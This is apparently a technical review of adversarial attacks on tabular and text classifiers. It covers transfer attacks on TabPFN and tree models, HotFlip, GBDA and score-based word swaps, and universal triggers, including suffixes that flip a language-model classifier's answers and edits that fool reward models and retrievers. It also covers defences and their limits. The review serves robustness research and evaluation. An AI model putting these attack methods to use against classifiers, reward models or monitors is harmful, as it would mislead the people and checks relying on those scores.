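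Gradient attacks run directly on TabPFN can make it look safer than it is. Scholten (2026), in *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, attacked version 2.0 on the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data, which has 30 measurements per tumour. With an L∞ budget of half a standard deviation per column, PGD on TabPFN itself succeeded on 24 of 142 test tumours. PGD on a logistic regression succeeded on 94, and TabPFN also misclassified 91 of those 94 altered rows (96.8%). TabPFN might have misclassified a few of the 91 without the attack, but the transferred attack still found far more errors than the direct one.

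The same pattern appeared on spam data. On radar data, transfer was weaker at small budgets and roughly equal in both directions. Scholten applied no feasibility rules, even though the tumour columns include radius, perimeter and area, which can't vary independently.

Djilani and colleagues' loan results, which do include rules, support the same conclusion. Running CAPGD on TabPFNv2 reduced its accuracy to 22.4%, while rows that CAA made on VIME, another of the five neural networks, reduced it to 9.9%.

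### Transfer to trees and neural networks

Djilani and colleagues also tested the CAA rows made on each model against all the others. This table compares the trees' accuracy under direct search with their accuracy under transferred attacks. The other two of the five neural networks are RLN and TabTransformer.

| Target and data | Direct search | Transfer from TabPFNv2 | Transfer from the best surrogate |
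|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, loans | 27.5% | 30.8% | 6.5% (VIME) |
| XGBoost, loans | 10.3% | 32.7% | 10.2% (VIME) |
| Random forest, phishing | 48.3% | 82.2% | 76.3% (RLN) |
| XGBoost, phishing | 16.3% | 53.1% | 46.6% (TabTransformer) |
| Random forest, intensive care | 11.0% | 29.0% | 11.9% (TabNet) |
| XGBoost, intensive care | 35.7% | 57.3% | 56.7% (TabICL) |

Attacks made on foundation models transfer to tree-based models, but on these datasets they never beat direct search. On the intensive-care data, the two foundation models were the best surrogates for XGBoost, but TabNet was a much better surrogate for the random forest.

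Transfer attacks can also beat direct search. On the loan data, adversarial rows crafted against VIME cut the random forest's accuracy to 6.5%, while MOEVA, which queried the forest roughly 10,000 times per row, cut it only to 27.5%. Direct querying therefore doesn't always find the worst case.

The results in the last column hold only if the attacker picks the right surrogate. Against the random forest on loans, choosing STG instead of VIME would have left the forest with 55.4% accuracy. The surrogates were also trained on the target's training data or a sample of it, which few outsiders would have.

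For the five neural networks, Simonetto and colleagues' MOEVA results provide the direct comparison. The transfer figures use the best surrogate for each network:

| Data | Direct search with scores | Best transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.8–55.4% | 5.5–59.8% |
| Phishing | 17.5–58.2% | 13.9–81.3% |
| Intensive care | 13.9–68.8% | 47.4–70.1% |

Direct search has the clearest advantage on the intensive-care data, where tree surrogates did especially poorly. Adversarial rows made on a random forest left RLN's accuracy at 77.5%, the same as without an attack, while rows made on some neural surrogates transferred well to trees. An attacker who doesn't know the type of model should therefore not use a tree as the only surrogate.

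If the target is a foundation model, the attacker can download the same model and needs to guess only the context. On intensive-care data, transferred attacks reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy from 70.5% to 36.9% when the attacker had a tenth of the context, and to 30.8% when the attacker had all of it. The difference was much larger on loan data, where accuracy fell to 46.0% with a tenth of the context and 9.2% with all of it. Keeping the context secret offers some protection, but how much depends on the data.

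### The in-context defence

Djilani and colleagues' defence changes the context instead of the model. It divides the context into five parts, attacks the rows in one part while the model uses the other four as context, and replaces the original rows with the altered ones, keeping their correct labels. It repeats this with the other parts for up to 20 rounds. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the models' weights on attacked rows.

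| Accuracy under CAA | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, no defence | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| TabPFNv2, fine-tuned weights | 12.0% | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| TabPFNv2, altered context | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, no defence | 10.2% | 20.2% | 30.5% |
| TabICL, fine-tuned weights | 20.4% | 22.6% | 32.2% |
| TabICL, altered context | 39.6% | 75.6% | 54.7% |

Altering the context worked much better than fine-tuning and only slightly reduced performance on unaltered rows. On the intensive-care data, TabICL found slightly more of the deaths, but its precision (the share of predicted deaths that were real) fell from 32.2% to 29.4%. An adversarially trained RLN was still more robust, with 66.6% accuracy under CAA.

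For the figures above, the researchers altered the contexts with CAA itself, though with a smaller budget of 0.3. When they altered the contexts with the weaker CAPGD instead, TabPFNv2 kept 94.7% accuracy on phishing under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, almost the same as without a defence. Djilani and colleagues expect the defence to work better against black-box attackers but didn't test this. Given Scholten's results, the most useful next test would use attacks made on other models.

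### From loans and networks to patients

The loan and network results show that trees and foundation models can fail on rows that obey the tested rules, and that an attacker may need only scores or labels to find those rows. These weaknesses come from the models, so we should expect them in clinical tables too, but the success rates don't carry over. When it chose columns by a random forest's ranking, Itzhakev and colleagues' surrogate attack succeeded on 70.9% to 85.7% of Twitter users but only 32.2% to 48.9% of intensive-care patients.

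They link this gap to the number of editable columns, which was 109 of 115 for Twitter users and 45 of 74 for patients. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack succeeded about half the time on video data, where only 9 of 23 columns were editable. The source of each value also matters. A borrower fills in much of a loan application, whereas a patient's record combines device readings, laboratory results and staff entries. An attacker who can falsify only one of these sources has fewer options than one who can edit all 45 columns.

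The intensive-care results are a better guide to hospital models than the loan or network results, but the two intensive-care studies are not fully independent because both took their patients from the WiDS Datathon, a 2020 data science competition. Its dataset represents each patient as a single row, with measurements such as the highest blood pressure on the first day, so the results don't show how attacks would affect models that take a sequence of visits as input.

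## How are single texts attacked?

A classifier correctly labels the patient feedback "The ward was noisy but the nurses could not have been kinder" as praise. Suppose each word's embedding has only two numbers, and "kinder" is (1.0, 1.0). If the gradient of the loss there is (−0.8, 0.6), PGD with an L2 step of 0.2 moves the embedding to (0.84, 1.12). No word has that embedding, so the attacker can't write the change as text.

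An attacker with gradients can estimate the effect of swapping whole words, move the embedding freely and look for a matching word afterwards, or adjust the probabilities of words instead of the words themselves. This invented vocabulary shows how the first two differ:

| Replacement for "kinder" | Embedding | Distance from "kinder" | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| nicer | (0.6, 1.3) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
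| gentler | (1.3, 0.8) | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| ruder | (−1.0, 0.4) | 2.09 | 1.24 |

### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient to compare complete swaps. For a model that looks up each token in an embedding table, their estimate for replacing token a with token b is

estimated rise in loss = (e_b − e_a) · g

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and g is the gradient at the original token. For "nicer", this is (−0.4)(−0.8) + (0.3)(0.6) = 0.50. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the estimates for every swap at every position. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, testing every single swap in this 12-word sentence would take nearly 360,000 queries.

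The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, so it is least reliable for words far from the original. It also does not account for meaning, which is why it ranks "ruder" first.

HotFlip uses a beam search to change several tokens. The search keeps the most promising partly altered texts, recomputes the gradient for each and adds another swap. HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps that shifts the rest of the word along.

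Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip for classifiers that read individual characters. They tested it on news stories in four categories, letting it change up to 10% of the characters. Every altered word had to be outside the vocabulary, so that the attack would produce typos instead of different words. HotFlip misled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even when only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence counted as successes.

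The attack was far less effective when it swapped words. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had the same part of speech and an embedding similarity above 0.8, and they did not replace common function words. With one or two swaps per film review, they found 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the reviews the classifier had originally labelled correctly.

An attacker who can't see inside the target model has to run HotFlip on a surrogate. *White-to-Black* (2019) trains a separate attack model on HotFlip's output, which lets it learn from many texts instead of starting a new search for each one. Wallace and colleagues' search for universal triggers uses the same kind of estimate as HotFlip.

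### PGD on embeddings

The second approach runs PGD on the embeddings and then maps each result to a real token, for example the nearest one. In the example, the step of 0.2 leaves the embedding 0.20 from "kinder" and 0.30 from "nicer". The nearest word is still "kinder", so the mapping undoes the step.

"Nicer" lies 0.50 from "kinder", exactly in the direction of the gradient, so any move shorter than 0.25 maps back to "kinder". If the attacker maps back after every step of 0.2, the sentence never changes. Taking two steps before mapping moves the embedding 0.4, and the nearest word is then "nicer".

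Spreading the same budget across the sentence can also leave the text unchanged. Moving four word embeddings by 0.2 each uses an L2 budget of 0.4, but all four may still map back to their original words. The model's loss can then be high on the perturbed embeddings but return to its original value once they are mapped to words, so success on the embeddings doesn't show that a successful adversarial text exists.

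Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, use a different mapping in their textual PGD. They add changes to the embeddings, and these changes grow as they pass through a language model. The model's word-prediction layer then turns the result back into text. This layer uses context, whereas the nearest-word rule is applied to each embedding separately. They report that the attack also works with gradients from a surrogate.

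### GBDA

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces the gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA), which doesn't choose words until the end. It gives every possible token at every position an adjustable number θ, and these numbers determine how likely each token is to appear. The model receives a weighted mix of embeddings, so the attacker can use the gradient to adjust θ.

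The weights come from the Gumbel-softmax:

wⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

- gⱼ is random noise, drawn again each time, which makes the mix behave like a random choice of token.
- T is the temperature. A low T puts nearly all the weight on one token.

Suppose only "kinder" and "nicer" are possible, with θ values of 2 and 1, and the noise adds 0.1 and 1.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.5. At T = 1, the weights are 0.40 and 0.60, and the mixed embedding is (0.76, 1.18), which is between the two words. At T = 0.1, the weights are 0.018 and 0.982, and the mixed embedding is almost exactly that of "nicer". At low temperatures, the attack therefore optimises inputs close to real text.

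GBDA minimises a sum of three terms:

attack loss + λ₁ · (unlikelihood of the text) + λ₂ · (1 − similarity)

The attack loss reaches zero once the target model scores a wrong answer above the correct one by a set margin. A language model measures how unlikely the text is, which discourages broken words. BERTScore measures similarity by using context-dependent embeddings to pair each original token with its closest match in the altered text. After 100 rounds of adjustment, the attacker draws whole texts from the resulting probabilities until one misleads the target model.

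With white-box access and up to 100 draws, GBDA cut BERT's accuracy on news stories from 95.1% to 2.5%. BERT is a widely used language model from 2018 that researchers fine-tune for classification. Guo and colleagues also optimised the probabilities on GPT-2 and submitted up to 1,000 draws per text to BERT, reading only the label. They compared this with three attacks that query BERT for scores. Two of these, BERT-Attack and BAE, take their substitutes from a language model that predicts hidden words. This is BERT's accuracy after each attack, with the average number of queries in brackets:

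| Data | No attack | GBDA from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | BAE | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news stories) | 95.1% | 8.8% (107) | 10.6% (213) | 13.0% (419) | 12.6% (357) |
| Yelp (reviews) | 97.3% | 2.6% (43) | 5.1% (273) | 12.0% (434) | 6.6% (743) |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.0% | 8.5% (116) | 11.4% (454) | 24.0% (592) | 13.6% (1,134) |

GBDA did best on all three datasets with the least information from the target. The same probabilities transferred to other models, reducing the accuracy of ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on the film reviews to between 12.1% and 17.4%.

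However, the query counts leave out the work on GPT-2, which Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned for the same task. An attacker without suitable training texts would first have to build such a surrogate. The transferred texts were also less similar to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.69 on the news stories, compared with 0.90 for the white-box attack on GPT-2. Guo and colleagues found that weakening the similarity term made the attack transfer better, so part of its success comes from larger changes to the text.

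*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) later combined both ideas. It limits each position to substitutes that a language model suggests, uses PGD to adjust the chance of choosing each one, and samples real words before computing the loss. Against BERT on short film reviews, this white-box attack succeeded on 93.5% of texts, compared with 85.7% for GBDA, and took about a third as long.

### Attacks that use only scores

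An attacker who sees scores can do without a surrogate. The usual method deletes one word at a time to find out which words matter, then tries substitutes for the most important ones. Suppose the classifier gives the patient feedback a praise probability of 0.81:

| Deleted word | Probability of praise | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| kinder | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| nurses | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| noisy | 0.93 | −0.12 |

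Ranking all 12 words takes 13 queries, including one for the original text. If the attacker then tries 20 substitutes for each of three words, the whole attack takes 73 queries.

The word "not" ranks first because deleting it turns praise into a complaint that the nurses "could have been kinder". Deletion finds the words that carry the meaning, which are also the words an attacker can least safely change. Many attacks therefore skip function words or check each substitute.

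Four well-known attacks follow this pattern in different ways:

| Attack | How it ranks words | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (2018) | By the change in score when it hides a word | Characters: swaps, replacements, deletions and insertions |
| TextBugger (2018) | By the drop in score after deletion, or by gradients if available | Characters, or whole words with similar embeddings |
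| PWWS (2019) | By a word's influence, weighted by the drop its best synonym causes | Whole words, using synonyms from the WordNet dictionary |
| TextFooler (2020) | By the drop in score after deletion | Whole words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech |

A spellchecker can undo many of DeepWordBug's edits, but it won't flag PWWS's synonyms. PWWS needs more queries than DeepWordBug to rank the words because it tries their synonyms before ranking them.

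These attacks date from 2018 to 2020, and most early tests used models from those years. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense*, ran three of them on complete test sets, using *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a library of published text attacks. Their targets included Qwen2.5, a much newer language model, in a version with under a billion parameters. These are the accuracies before and after each attack:

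| Model and task | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 92.1% | 6.3% | 30.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5, film reviews | 93.5% | 5.7% | 34.7% | 16.9% |
| BERT, subjective or objective sentences | 97.4% | 25.3% | 63.2% | 42.0% |
| BERT, paraphrase or not | 84.4% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.4% |

Qwen2.5 was barely more robust than BERT on the film reviews, where attacks on BERT needed only 41 to 128 queries on average. The paraphrase results need more caution, because replacing one word can stop two sentences from meaning the same thing, and the model may then be right to change its answer.

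### Does the altered text still mean the same?

Attacks use automatic checks to keep the correct label the same after the text is changed. These checks may require a minimum similarity between the embeddings of the old and new word, a matching part of speech, or a minimum similarity between the two sentences, as measured with another model. Attacks can also use a language model to filter out text that reads badly.

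None of these checks tests the label directly. Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts, so their embeddings can be close. "Kinder" and "ruder" are the same part of speech, and the sentence is fluent with either. A sentence-level score can stay high when only one of 12 words changes.

In some of the examples that Guo and colleagues present as successes, the attack changes the meaning of the text. In one, the model has to decide how two sentences about pesticides relate. The first refers to official limits, and the second contradicts it by stating that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration. GBDA replaces "no" with "varying", and the model stops predicting a contradiction. The new prediction seems reasonable, because the edited sentence no longer denies that limits exist. In another example, the attack replaces Turkey with Barcelona as the party in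 talks about joining the European Union.

How often the checks fail depends on the kind of edit. To test HotFlip's character changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues asked people to classify 600 news stories, half of them altered. Median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered stories, so the typos rarely hid the meaning. Word substitution is riskier. Hou and colleagues warn that score-based attacks tend to produce ambiguous or invalid texts, most of which change the meaning and can mislead people as well as models. They don't give a failure rate for each check.

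Uncertainty about whether an attack changed a text's correct label can greatly affect the result. TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 92.1% to 6.3%, a drop of 85.8 percentage points. If half of the successful texts had a new correct label, only 42.9 points of that drop would be real errors, and accuracy under valid attacks would be 49.2%. Testers should therefore have people label a sample of the successful texts without seeing the originals. This check matters even more for medical text, where a near-synonym can name a different condition.

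### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to a model's training data, with their original labels. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier in several ways and then attacked it with HotFlip:

| Training | Error on unaltered text | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 98.2% |
| With random character changes | 8.6% | 95.6% |
| With noise added to the embeddings along the gradient | 8.0% | 87.4% |
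| With HotFlip's character swaps | 7.7% | 69.3% |

Training on real altered text worked best, but producing it is slow. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) cites this slowness as the reason for running PGD on the embeddings during training instead. Training can use the altered embeddings directly, without mapping them back to real words as an attack must. The protection is modest. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training with PGD raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 12.6% on film reviews and took 3.3 times as long as ordinary training.

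Training against a single attack can also give a misleading result. In Hou and colleagues' tests, training on TextFooler's output reduced TextFooler's success rate from 82.8% to 43.6%, but five other attacks still succeeded on 65.8% to 81.8% of texts.

Wang and colleagues' own defence finds the direction in which a sentence's token embeddings vary most and removes it, without using any attacked texts. This raised accuracy under TextFooler to 30.4% on film reviews. However, the method calculates the direction with some randomness. On the paraphrase task, accuracy under TextFooler was 17.2% with the randomised calculation but only 3.9% with an exact one, close to the 2.3% of an undefended model. Random variation in the model's scores may have disrupted the attacks' searches without making its decisions more robust. Attacked texts made against a different model would be a good test of this,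 because making them requires no scores from the target.

### Text scoring models and the attack budget

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compared defences on three kinds of model. Retrievers find passages that match a search query, rerankers sort those passages more carefully, and reward models score a language model's answers during its training. An attack succeeds if an altered irrelevant passage ranks first, or if an altered bad answer scores higher than a good one.

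The attacks made simple edits to characters and words, HotFlip swaps, or swaps that a language model suggested. A further attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeded if its score rose. For the edits and swaps, the search kept 16 versions of a text, tried 16 changes to each, and repeated this up to 512 times. These are the success rates against a reward model based on Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters:

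| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip | Suggested words | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| PGD on embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combination of these methods | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

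The combination worked best overall, and the model was almost as accurate on unaltered texts as before. PGD on the embeddings gave little protection on its own. None of the methods did much to stop the suggested-words attack, which requires no gradients. Some of the successful attacks may be invalid, however. In one of the study's examples, where the search query was about caffeine, 113 swaps turned the second half of a passage about trees into sentences about coffee. After that many changes, a tester can't assume that an irrelevant passage is still irrelevant.

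Larger models were not reliably safer either. Among three reward models from the same family, simple edits succeeded on 86.0% of texts against the 1-billion-parameter model, 57.3% against the 3-billion-parameter model and 84.0% against the 8-billion-parameter model. All three are small compared with today's leading language models, so these results can't show how much more robust the leading models are.

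Tamber and colleagues also showed how much a defence's apparent strength depends on the attack budget. They attacked two retrievers with simple edits, one with ordinary training and one that they had trained heavily against such edits:

| Search | Most versions tried per text | Success, ordinary retriever | Success, trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 texts kept, 8 changes each, 128 rounds | 8,192 | 72.2% | 9.3% |
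| 16 texts kept, 16 changes each, 512 rounds | 131,072 | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Training appears to prevent 87% of the successful attacks with the smaller search, but only 22% with the larger one. The trained retriever still had adversarial examples for most texts, but the smaller search stopped before finding them.

The training still helps against an attacker who can send only a few thousand queries per text, whose success rate would be closer to 9.3% than to 78.0%. But an attacker who can run the search on a copy of the model, or spread the queries over months, doesn't have that limit. A robustness test should therefore report the attack's success rate at several query budgets, including one large enough that extra queries no longer help.

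## How are universal triggers found, and do they transfer?

An attacker searches for a universal trigger only once, whereas attacking single texts requires a new search for every input. The idea comes from image research, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single pattern of small pixel changes could mislead a classifier on most photographs (recounted in Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*). In text, a trigger consists of whole tokens, usually placed before or after the input.

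### The search

Wallace and colleagues look for the trigger t with the lowest average loss over many inputs:

minimise over t: average over x of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

- x is an input from the dataset.
- (t; x) is the same input with the trigger in front of it.
- f is the model's prediction.
- ỹ is the wrong answer the attacker wants.
- L is the loss measured against ỹ, so it is low when the model gives the wrong answer with confidence.

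The search goes as follows:

1. Start with a placeholder, such as "the the the", in front of a batch of inputs.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each trigger token and average it over the batch.
3. Score every token in the vocabulary as a replacement, using HotFlip's estimate (e′ − e) · g, where e is the current embedding, e′ the candidate's and g the averaged gradient.
4. For each position, keep the candidates with the lowest scores, for example the best 20.
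5. Put each candidate into the trigger, run the model on the batch, and keep the triggers with the lowest actual loss.
6. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

Suppose the averaged gradient is (0.5, −1) and the current token's embedding is (0, 0). Candidate A has the embedding (1, 1) and candidate B has (−1, 0.5):

- A scores 1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = −0.5.
- B scores −1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = −1.0.

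The search minimizes the loss, so B looks better, though it need not be the best choice for every input. For example, a batch of two texts with gradients (0.9, −0.4) and (0.1, −1.6) would have the average gradient above. On the second text alone, A would be the better choice, scoring −1.5 to B's −0.9. But A would raise the loss on the first text by an estimated 0.5, while B would lower it on both.

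These scores are only estimates, so step 5 tests the candidates on the model. Wallace and colleagues found that testing more candidates greatly improved the triggers. They also tried PGD on the embeddings, but it converged more slowly. Searches from different starting points reached similar losses, so a model has many effective triggers, and blocking one wouldn't remove the weakness.

### Sentiment, inference and reading comprehension

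The sentiment target was a neural network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The search could not use words that express sentiment. A three-word trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. On positive reviews, accuracy was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

In the inference task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Here the trigger was one word in front of the second sentence. The search used gradients from two models, ESIM and DA, and Wallace and colleagues held back a third, DA-ELMo, to test transfer. These are the accuracies without a trigger and the averages over the five best triggers:

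| Correct answer | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (held back) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.0% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

The strongest trigger for entailment pairs was "nobody", which made DA answer "contradiction" for 99.43% of them. A reader might agree with some of these answers, because "nobody" can seem to negate the sentence that follows it. But "championship" negates nothing and still reduced DA's accuracy on the same pairs to 0.06%, so negation can't be the whole explanation.

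Reading-comprehension models answer a question by selecting words from a passage. The triggers for these models contained a false answer chosen in advance, such as "new york" for questions that begin with "where", and the search optimised the words around it. The model selected exactly the false answer for 31.6% of "why" questions and 44.0% to 48.3% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" after the search made the trigger slightly more effective, so an attacker can change the false answer without a new search.

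### Why one text works on many inputs

Wallace and colleagues trace the inference triggers to bias in the training data. They measured how strongly each word goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = ln( p(label | word) / p(label) )

"Nobody" had the highest PMI with the label "contradiction", so a model can learn to treat the word as evidence of a contradiction without comparing the two sentences. Other high-PMI words also worked as triggers without any search. Putting "no" in front of the second sentence reduced DA's accuracy on entailment to 2.26%, and "tv" reduced it to 1.45%. An attacker who has the training data may therefore not need gradients or queries.

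The same reasoning may explain why contradictions resist attack. These models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase the overlap for every pair.

Bias explains less of the reading-comprehension results. Triggers built from high-PMI words did only slightly better than inserting the false answer alone. But when Wallace and colleagues shortened every question to its first word, such as "who?", the triggers succeeded on 96% to 100% of questions. The model mostly chose answers by type, such as a name or a date, and the trigger supplied one of the right type.

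### More natural triggers

The triggers from this search are usually nonsense, which a reader or a simple filter can notice. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) searches the outputs of a text generator instead. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into a phrase, and the attack runs PGD on that vector to raise the classifier's loss. An L2 budget keeps the vector close to its random starting point, because the generator writes poor English from unusual vectors. This budget doesn't limit how much text the attacker adds. After 256 runs, the attack picks the phrase that best combines fluency, as measured by the language model GPT-2, with low classifier accuracy.

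These are the classifier's accuracies with eight-word triggers from each method:

| Correct answer | No trigger | Natural trigger | Wallace and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 89.0% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Negative review | 82.6% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Entailment | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neutral | 86.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Contradiction | 79.8% | 26.8% | 23.0% |

Making the triggers natural weakened the attack slightly on the inference task and more on the reviews. People rated 44% of the texts with natural triggers as natural, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for unaltered texts.

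Readable triggers also make label preservation harder, because their meaning can change the correct label. Song and colleagues' trigger for neutral pairs describes a man who drowned and died. If the first sentence describes a man playing football, adding this trigger to the second arguably creates a contradiction, in which case the model would be right to change its answer. A nonsense trigger is less likely to change the correct label.

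### Unfair contract clauses

In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) study a case where the attacker has an obvious motive. Some software warns consumers about unfair clauses in online terms of service, and a company might want its own clauses to pass. The target was LEGAL-BERT, a language model for legal text, which the researchers fine-tuned on labelled clauses from 40 contracts. They used Wallace and colleagues' search to make unfair clauses look fair, with triggers at the beginning, middle or end of the clause:

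| Trigger length | Accuracy on unfair clauses |
|---|---|
| No trigger | 80.1% |
| 3 tokens | 56.7–62.9% |
| 5 tokens | 31.4–48.1% |
| 8 tokens | 12.8–22.6% |

The 80.1% is also the model's F1 score for unfair clauses, which combines missed clauses with false alarms. If it isn't the accuracy as well, the true drop in accuracy could be somewhat larger or smaller.

Most of these triggers are courtroom vocabulary, such as words about witnesses and testimony, which has little to do with whether a clause is fair. The reverse attack, which makes fair clauses look unfair, is less convincing. One of its triggers is "not liable whenever", and adding this to the start of a clause may actually make the clause unfair.

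Xu and colleagues also made triggers from the training data alone. High-PMI words are often rare, so they used local mutual information (LMI) as well, which multiplies the PMI by the share of all clauses that contain the word and have the label. Suppose 90% of 10,000 clauses are fair. One word occurs in three clauses, all fair, and another in 1,000 clauses, 970 of them fair:

| Word | PMI with "fair" | LMI with "fair" |
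|---|---|---|
| In 3 clauses | 0.105 | 0.00003 |
| In 1,000 clauses | 0.075 | 0.0073 |

PMI ranks rare words highest, even if they hardly appear in the training data, while LMI ranks common words higher. The eight words with the highest LMI reduced accuracy to around 60%, while the eight with the highest PMI left it at about 76%. Eight words chosen by counting therefore reduced accuracy about as much as three tokens chosen with gradients, so a leak of the training data would give an attacker a weaker but still useful trigger.

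In a small test, 19 people tried to pick out the altered sentence from four. On average, they were 21% more accurate when the search could use word fragments and special symbols than when it could not. Excluding fragments and symbols made the attack only slightly weaker.

### A search that needs only probabilities

Liu and colleagues replaced the gradient with the probabilities that Jev returns. Their search tests suffixes, which are texts added to the end of a document. It scores each suffix by the average probability of the wrong answer over ten documents, which serves the same purpose as the average loss in Wallace and colleagues' objective. In each round, the search keeps the best 16 suffixes and makes 64 new ones from them by replacing, inserting, deleting or moving words, using a list of about 110 words for replacements and insertions. Because Jev's answers vary slightly, the search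 repeats the query three times before it accepts a success. It then deletes any words the suffix doesn't need.

The attacks targeted documents for which Jev correctly and confidently answered "yes" to a question, such as whether a news story is about sport. An attack succeeded if it changed the answer to "no", so the results don't show how easily a suffix could turn a correct "no" into "yes".

Before searching for triggers, the researchers tested fixed prompt injections (instructions hidden in the text) on a set of emails. None changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests, even when the injection included a forged answer in Jev's own format. A robustness test that used only these injections would have found no weakness.

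The search found a universal trigger. On nine other datasets of documents, a separate search for each target changed the answer on 58 of 180 targets (32%). Each search was limited to 2,000 queries, which take about two minutes. Most successes came after more than 1,000 queries, and the success rate was still rising when the budget ran out, so 32% is probably an underestimate. Eight of the 58 successes were unreliable, changing the answer in fewer than six of ten repeated queries.

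A single suffix per dataset changed the answer on 114 of 264 documents (43%) that the search had not used. The rate ranged from 10% on news stories and scientific abstracts to 67% on patents. A neutral note of the same kind did not change any answers.

A reusable suffix did better than searches tailored to each document, but the universal search could test 5,000 candidates on ten documents each. That is 50,000 queries, 25 times the budget for a single document, and would take about 50 minutes at the same speed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that universal suffixes are easier to find.

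The suffixes depend on exact wording. When Liu and colleagues removed or rearranged parts of them, no variant changed more than 4% of the answers. Rewording incoming text before classification might therefore stop a known suffix, although an attacker could look for one that survives rewording. Explicitly warning Jev that the text was untrusted did not weaken five of the nine suffixes. None of the nine gives an order, so a rule against following orders would do little to stop them.

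### Transfer across inputs, tasks and models

A trigger can transfer in three ways, and success in one doesn't imply success in another.

In tests of transfer **across inputs**, only the text changes, while the model and the question stay the same. The 43% measures this kind of transfer, and so do Wallace and colleagues' drops in accuracy, which come from texts they had not used in the search.

**Across tasks**, the model stays the same but the question changes. An ordinary classifier has only one task, but many applications can share one typed decision model, so an attacker could develop a suffix on one application and use it on another. Liu and colleagues tried each of their nine suffixes on the other eight datasets, which all ask different questions. One suffix, found on full-length scientific papers, changed the answer on 90% to 100% of documents in five other tasks, without any queries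 to search for a better one.

That suffix was exceptional. The average over all 72 combinations of suffix and dataset was 18%, and without the best suffix it can't have been more than about 13%. An attacker would also need to find out which suffix transfers well, for example by testing several on tasks they can query.

Text length may explain why this suffix did so well on other datasets. It changed the answer on only 50% of the unseen papers in its own dataset, but a suffix that can outweigh an entire paper has much less text to outweigh in a news story or an abstract. On court decisions, which are also long, it changed only 45% of the answers, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

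**Across models**, the task stays the same but another model performs it. The inference triggers transferred almost perfectly to the held-back model, probably because all three models had learned from the same biased data. The reading-comprehension triggers transferred less evenly. Wallace and colleagues made them on BiDAF, a simple model, and tested them on three others. This is how often each model selected the false answer:

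| Question | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

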